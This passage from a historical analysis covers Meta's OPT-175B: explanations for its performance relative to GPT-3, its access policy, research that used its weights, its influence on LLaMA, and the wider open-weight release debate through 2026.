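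Yang, however, mostly used "GPT-3" to mean the latest instruction-tuned versions. HELM shows a large gap between those and OPT-175B but no clear gap between OPT-175B and davinci, so it does not support the charge of failure as Yang defined it. The best evidence for Yang's view is the few-shot shortfall reported in the OPT paper. Yang's proposed causes are still worth testing because they might explain that shortfall or show how OPT-175B could have been better.

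Yang's most plausible explanation is that OpenAI used a classifier (a program that sorts text by quality) to remove poor web pages from its training text, while the OPT and BLOOM teams did not. Zhang and colleagues partly agreed. They criticised the common practice of training models on as much data as possible with little selection, and guessed that PaLM's strong results came mainly from better and more varied data. They had also made OPT's training text less varied by dropping parts of the Pile, some of them because they seemed to make training unstable in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

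Duplicate documents are a related problem. The OPT team compared documents by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The OPT team removed duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.95. They found the Pile especially full of duplicates and advised others to clean it further. Yang took this to mean that many duplicates remained and might have hurt OPT, but also mentioned newer research suggesting that duplicates matter less than previously thought.

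Yang also blamed float16, the 16-bit number format in which the OPT team stored the model's weights. Its largest value is 65,504, so the large numbers that appear when training goes wrong can overflow. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent numbers up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$, but with less precision. BigScience had seen training diverge in early experiments with float16 and used bfloat16 for BLOOM's final run, which was much smoother.

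That is good evidence that float16 made training less stable, but not that it made the finished model worse. BLOOM used the better format and still scored lower than OPT-175B on HELM. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs, and by Yang's own account float16 was the only 16-bit option on those chips. If GPT-3 used it too, the format cannot by itself explain why one model succeeded and the other failed.

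The OPT team's mid-run changes are another possible cause. Yang contrasted them with the simpler restarts that Google's engineers used for PaLM. But OpenAI did not explain how it handled instability in GPT-3, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-3 had fewer such changes. If the changes had badly damaged OPT-175B, it would probably have fallen further behind GPT-3 than the smaller OPT models did, but Zhang and colleagues reported no such drop in their zero-shot averages.

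No controlled experiment has separated these causes. That would require training models that differ in only one respect, and Yang thought even one more run of OPT-175B's size was too expensive.

### Training data and the Chinchilla result

About five weeks before OPT's release, researchers at DeepMind reported that most large language models had too many parameters for the amount of text used to train them. They found that, to make the best use of a given amount of computing, developers should scale parameters and training tokens in roughly equal proportion, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

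The following figures come from Yang's summary of each model's training data, with the last two columns calculated from it.

| Model | Tokens in the collected data | Tokens seen in training | Average passes over the data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion | 1.1 | 2.1 |
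| PaLM | 780 billion | 770 billion | 1.0 | 1.4 |

By DeepMind's rule, OPT-175B was far too large for its data. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with $N$ parameters and $20N$ training tokens would use the $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations of a GPT-3-sized run when

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times 20}} \approx 51 \times 10^9$$

Meta could have used the same amount of computing to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. According to DeepMind's findings, that model would have performed better and needed less computing to run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that many models like OPT might be under-trained and suggested that further training could improve OPT. However, they found that DeepMind's Chinchilla did only about as well as other models of its size on the tasks in the OPT paper, so the advantage does not appear on every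 test.

Too little training cannot explain a gap between OPT-175B and GPT-3, because both were trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. PaLM, which Yang counted as a success, was trained on even fewer per parameter, although its total computation was about eight times as large. Data repetition is the more relevant difference. Meta trained OPT-175B on its data 1.7 times over on average, whereas OpenAI had more text than it used and could repeat only the sources it rated most highly. This difference fits Yang's argument about data quality better than the argument about training length.

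### OPT-IML and the effect of instruction tuning

Meta later instruction-tuned OPT to produce OPT-IML, which can be compared more fairly with OpenAI's tuned models. Yang judged both OPT-IML and BLOOMZ, the tuned version of BLOOM, "still much worse" than OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's tuned PaLM, but gave no scores for this comparison.

BigScience tuned its open-weight model BLOOM to produce BLOOMZ. Tuning substantially raised zero-shot accuracy on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where BLOOM's accuracy had been close to guessing. But the share of HumanEval programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 15.5% to 12.1%.

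If OPT-IML was as far behind OpenAI's models as Yang thought, instruction tuning alone did not close the gap. That would not prove that OPT-175B was a worse base model than GPT-3, because Meta's tuning may have been worse than OpenAI's. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not made public how it tuned its models.

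## OPT's influence on LLaMA and later open-weight models

Meta had released open models in 2021, before OPT. Eleven of OPT's 19 authors had worked on them, though Zhang and Roller had not. The software company Salesforce had also released models.

OPT-175B stood out mainly for its size, with almost nine times as many parameters as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and more than 13 times as many as Meta's largest earlier conventional model. Zhang and colleagues knew of no other open-source code that could train a model this large on Nvidia GPUs without pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different machines.

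### Access to OPT-175B and BLOOM

BLOOM's licence allowed commercial use, unlike OPT-175B's, but prohibited 13 uses, such as giving medical advice and publishing machine-generated text without disclosing its origin. Anyone who shared BLOOM or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions. Meta could reject applicants before they downloaded OPT-175B, whereas BigScience could object only after someone had broken the rules.

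Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the limits of large language models before they came into wide commercial use. They also argued that sharing one trained model would spare other laboratories the computation and carbon emissions of training their own.

Early critics raised opposing concerns. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, welcomed the release in an interview with MIT Technology Review but warned that OPT-175B could produce harmful content, both directly and through applications that others built on it. Maarten Sap complained that few laboratories had the hardware to use it.

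By 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after the release, Meta AI had received more than 4,500 requests for access and approved 668 institutions in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. That is at most 15% of the requests, although Meta was still expanding access. Ben Cottier later guessed that about 1,000 people could get the weights in the first year, with a range of 200 to 3,000. The true number was probably higher than 1,000, since a university could easily have had several users.

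### Research with the weights

Meta AI gave eleven examples of what applicants wanted to do, from protein design to proving lemmas. Only two, moderating online platforms and analysing bias in survey interviews, clearly concerned the kinds of harm that the OPT team had cited as a reason for the release. These were plans, so they provide little evidence of what the applicants found.

Meta built BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022, on OPT-175B. The OPT team had warned that the model could make false statements and needed further training on curated conversations before being used for dialogue. According to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Meta withdrew BlenderBot 3 amid controversy over its false statements and became more cautious as a result.

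Compression research made better use of the weights. A model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each needs

$$\text{memory} = \frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

which is 350 gigabytes for OPT-175B at 16 bits, but only about 66 gigabytes at 3 bits. Simply rounding every weight to so few bits ruins the model. GPTQ, a method that Elias Frantar and colleagues published in October 2022, rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. It compressed OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU.

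Frantar and colleagues measured the loss in quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, it rose from 8.34 to 8.37 at 4 bits and to 8.68 at 3 bits. The 3-bit version fitted on a single 80-gigabyte A100, which largely answered Sap's complaint. A follow-up method, SparseGPT, set about 60% of the weights to zero with little loss.

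Nobody could have done this work through an API. But Frantar and colleagues also tested both methods on BLOOM, so the research would probably have gone ahead without OPT. OPT added comparable models in a range of sizes, which helped show that larger models tolerate compression better.

### Links between OPT and LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its access policy is the best evidence that OPT served as a precedent. Meta again used a non-commercial licence and an application form. The announcement described the groups who could apply in almost the same words as the OPT paper, so it was probably based on OPT's terms.

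Some of the same people were involved in OPT and LLaMA. Naman Goyal, one of OPT's three lead authors, was among the 14 authors of the LLaMA paper. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) thanked Zhang and Roller for help with removing duplicate data. The OPT team had thanked colleagues including Armand Joulin, another LLaMA author, for supporting its project inside Meta.

Touvron and colleagues also used OPT as a baseline. They compared LLaMA-65B with OPT-175B on stereotypes and an instruction-tuned LLaMA with OPT-IML, and they used OPT-175B's logs to find how long its training run lasted and estimate its carbon emissions. Their main accuracy comparisons, however, were with GPT-3 and with models from Google and DeepMind.

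These links do not show that Meta released LLaMA because of OPT. Meta had been releasing language models since 2021 and might well have released LLaMA anyway. OPT's clearest contribution was a ready-made procedure for releasing a large model to researchers.

### LLaMA's design and results

OPT had little visible influence on LLaMA's design. The OPT team copied GPT-3's size, while Touvron and colleagues wanted models that were cheap to run. If a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D$ tokens and later processes $U$ tokens in use, its lifetime computation is roughly

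$$C \approx 6ND + 2NU$$

The compute used to run a model keeps growing for as long as people use it, so training a smaller model for longer than DeepMind's Chinchilla rule recommends can reduce total compute. Touvron and colleagues noted that the rule recommends training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, yet their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. They trained LLaMA-13B on about 77 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for OPT-175B.

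The LLaMA team credited the main changes to the standard architecture to GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model. LLaMA and OPT shared some optimizer settings, but the OPT team had largely followed GPT-3's, so the match is weak evidence of OPT's influence. The LLaMA team filtered its training data with a classifier that discarded web pages unlike those cited on Wikipedia. Jingfeng Yang had blamed OPT's shortcomings on the lack of such a filter.

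Touvron and colleagues named OPT and BLOOM among the few models not trained on private or undocumented data, but added that none were "competitive with PaLM-62B or Chinchilla". They reported that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests.

| Test (accuracy, %) | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 |
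| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| ARC Easy | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| MMLU (five examples) | 43.9 | 46.9 |

LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 in seven of these nine comparisons, mostly by small margins. Its largest lead was on BoolQ, where the OPT team had found GPT-3's scores erratic. The GPT-3 scores came from earlier papers, so differences in testing could account for some of the narrower gaps. Even a tie would have been impressive, because LLaMA-13B took about $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train by the standard approximation, a quarter of GPT-3's total, and it ran on one V100 GPU, while Meta's code for OPT-175B needed 16.

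OPT's most unusual practice was publishing a day-by-day training log, which the LLaMA team did not do. Touvron and colleagues published loss curves and training settings. They thanked three colleagues for help with training stability but did not describe what had gone wrong.

### The dispute over computing power

In 2023 the technology publication The Information reported that Meta's language model researchers had fought over GPUs. According to the article's opening, quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023), many LLaMA researchers left because of a battle with another Meta team "working on a rival model that the company ultimately abandoned". The quoted passage does not identify that team.

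In *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, McKay summarizes the report more fully and identifies the rivals as the OPT team. In this account, a mostly US-based group released OPT-175B in 2022 while a Paris group began work on the smaller LLaMA, which it believed could compete with larger models. The Paris researchers felt that OPT was getting too much of the computing power. Meta eventually scrapped "the OPT model" and moved people from both teams to Llama 2. Joelle Pineau, who led the laboratory, confirmed only "some tension" between the Llama team and others.

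Meta had already released OPT-175B, so the abandoned model was presumably a successor. It may have been the 546-billion-parameter model whose loss spikes Igor Molybog, Zhang and others described in April 2023, but neither account of the report says so.

If McKay is right, OPT competed with LLaMA for resources before it lent LLaMA any prestige. The Paris team still got substantial computing power eventually. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 A100s for about five months. Resentment of OPT also does not fully explain the departures. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* reports that six of the 14 LLaMA authors (about 43%) and eight of the 19 OPT authors (about 42%) had left. Both teams worked at a company that was short of high-end chips and, according to insiders, had a chief AI scientist who was unenthusiastic about language models.

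### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted its weights online as a torrent, so people who had never applied for access could download them. Meta could not recall the copies, a problem OpenAI had given as a reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API.

Meta dropped the research-only restriction in July 2023. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes that the first LLaMA models were for research only, while Llama 2 also allowed commercial use. The main exception was that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The research-only restriction was the part of LLaMA's release that most resembled OPT's, and it had lasted less than five months. Later open-weight developers mostly followed the Llama 2 approach of letting people download a model and build products with it.

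### Safety research and the spread of capabilities

In late 2022, Cottier saw GPT-NeoX, OPT-175B and BLOOM as a reaction against closed models, and worried that such releases spread capabilities to people who could not have developed them. With OPT-175B, laboratories could request the weights of a model like GPT-3 from Meta instead of having to train one themselves.

Cottier nevertheless expected access to OPT-175B and BLOOM to have only a small effect on progress. The central estimate was that it would bring forward improvements on practical language tasks by half a month, with a range of zero to two months. Leading developers already had better models and their own training code. Other researchers could do much of their work through APIs, and another open-weight model of similar size, GLM-130B, appeared in August 2022. Cottier thought it more important to change what leading developers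 published about new advances than to stop others from releasing equivalents more than a year later.

Zhang and colleagues had argued that outside researchers needed the weights to study bias and toxicity. Cottier agreed that access helped with some research into how models work. But anyone who can train a model further can also train it for abuse. GPTQ shows how hard it is to support research without also aiding abuse, since it makes models cheaper to run for everyone.

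The OPT team had the stronger argument in the case of OPT-175B. Meta screened applicants, the model was two years behind the leading models, and by Cottier's own figures it advanced the field by weeks at most. That defence does not apply to later open-weight models, which are far more capable and can be downloaded by anyone.

### Meta's Muse models and the leading open-weight models in 2026

Meta became more guarded about open releases as its ambitions grew. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and said that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta did not at first release the weights of its next family of models, Muse.

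Meta partly reversed this policy in 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the larger model's licence as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free.

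PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2. Meta had launched a newer version, 1.3, six weeks before it released Muse Spark Open. At the launch of 1.3, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that Meta would not say whether it would release that version's weights.

Zuckerberg's main argument for openness is now about the danger of concentrated power. In an August essay quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned that control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments would be bad for everyone else. He also wanted the United States to lower barriers to open models so they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*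 (2026).

Meta still uses the OPT team's argument, but it plays a smaller role. The company says open weights are "part of how safety work advances across the field", but it no longer limits them to researchers. Instead, it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it against its own thresholds for severe risks. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* adds that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases.

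Meta no longer makes the leading open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot held first place on 3 December 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon Ergo led the American models. For each model, Raschka calculated how long before its release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind closed models at release |
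|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

OPT-175B came out about 23 months after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API. The shorter delays since then make the risks of release more pressing. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights.

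In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% probability that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models while deliberately spreading its capabilities, and named Meta as a candidate. Every release in Raschka's list was within a year of the best models, although closed laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models.
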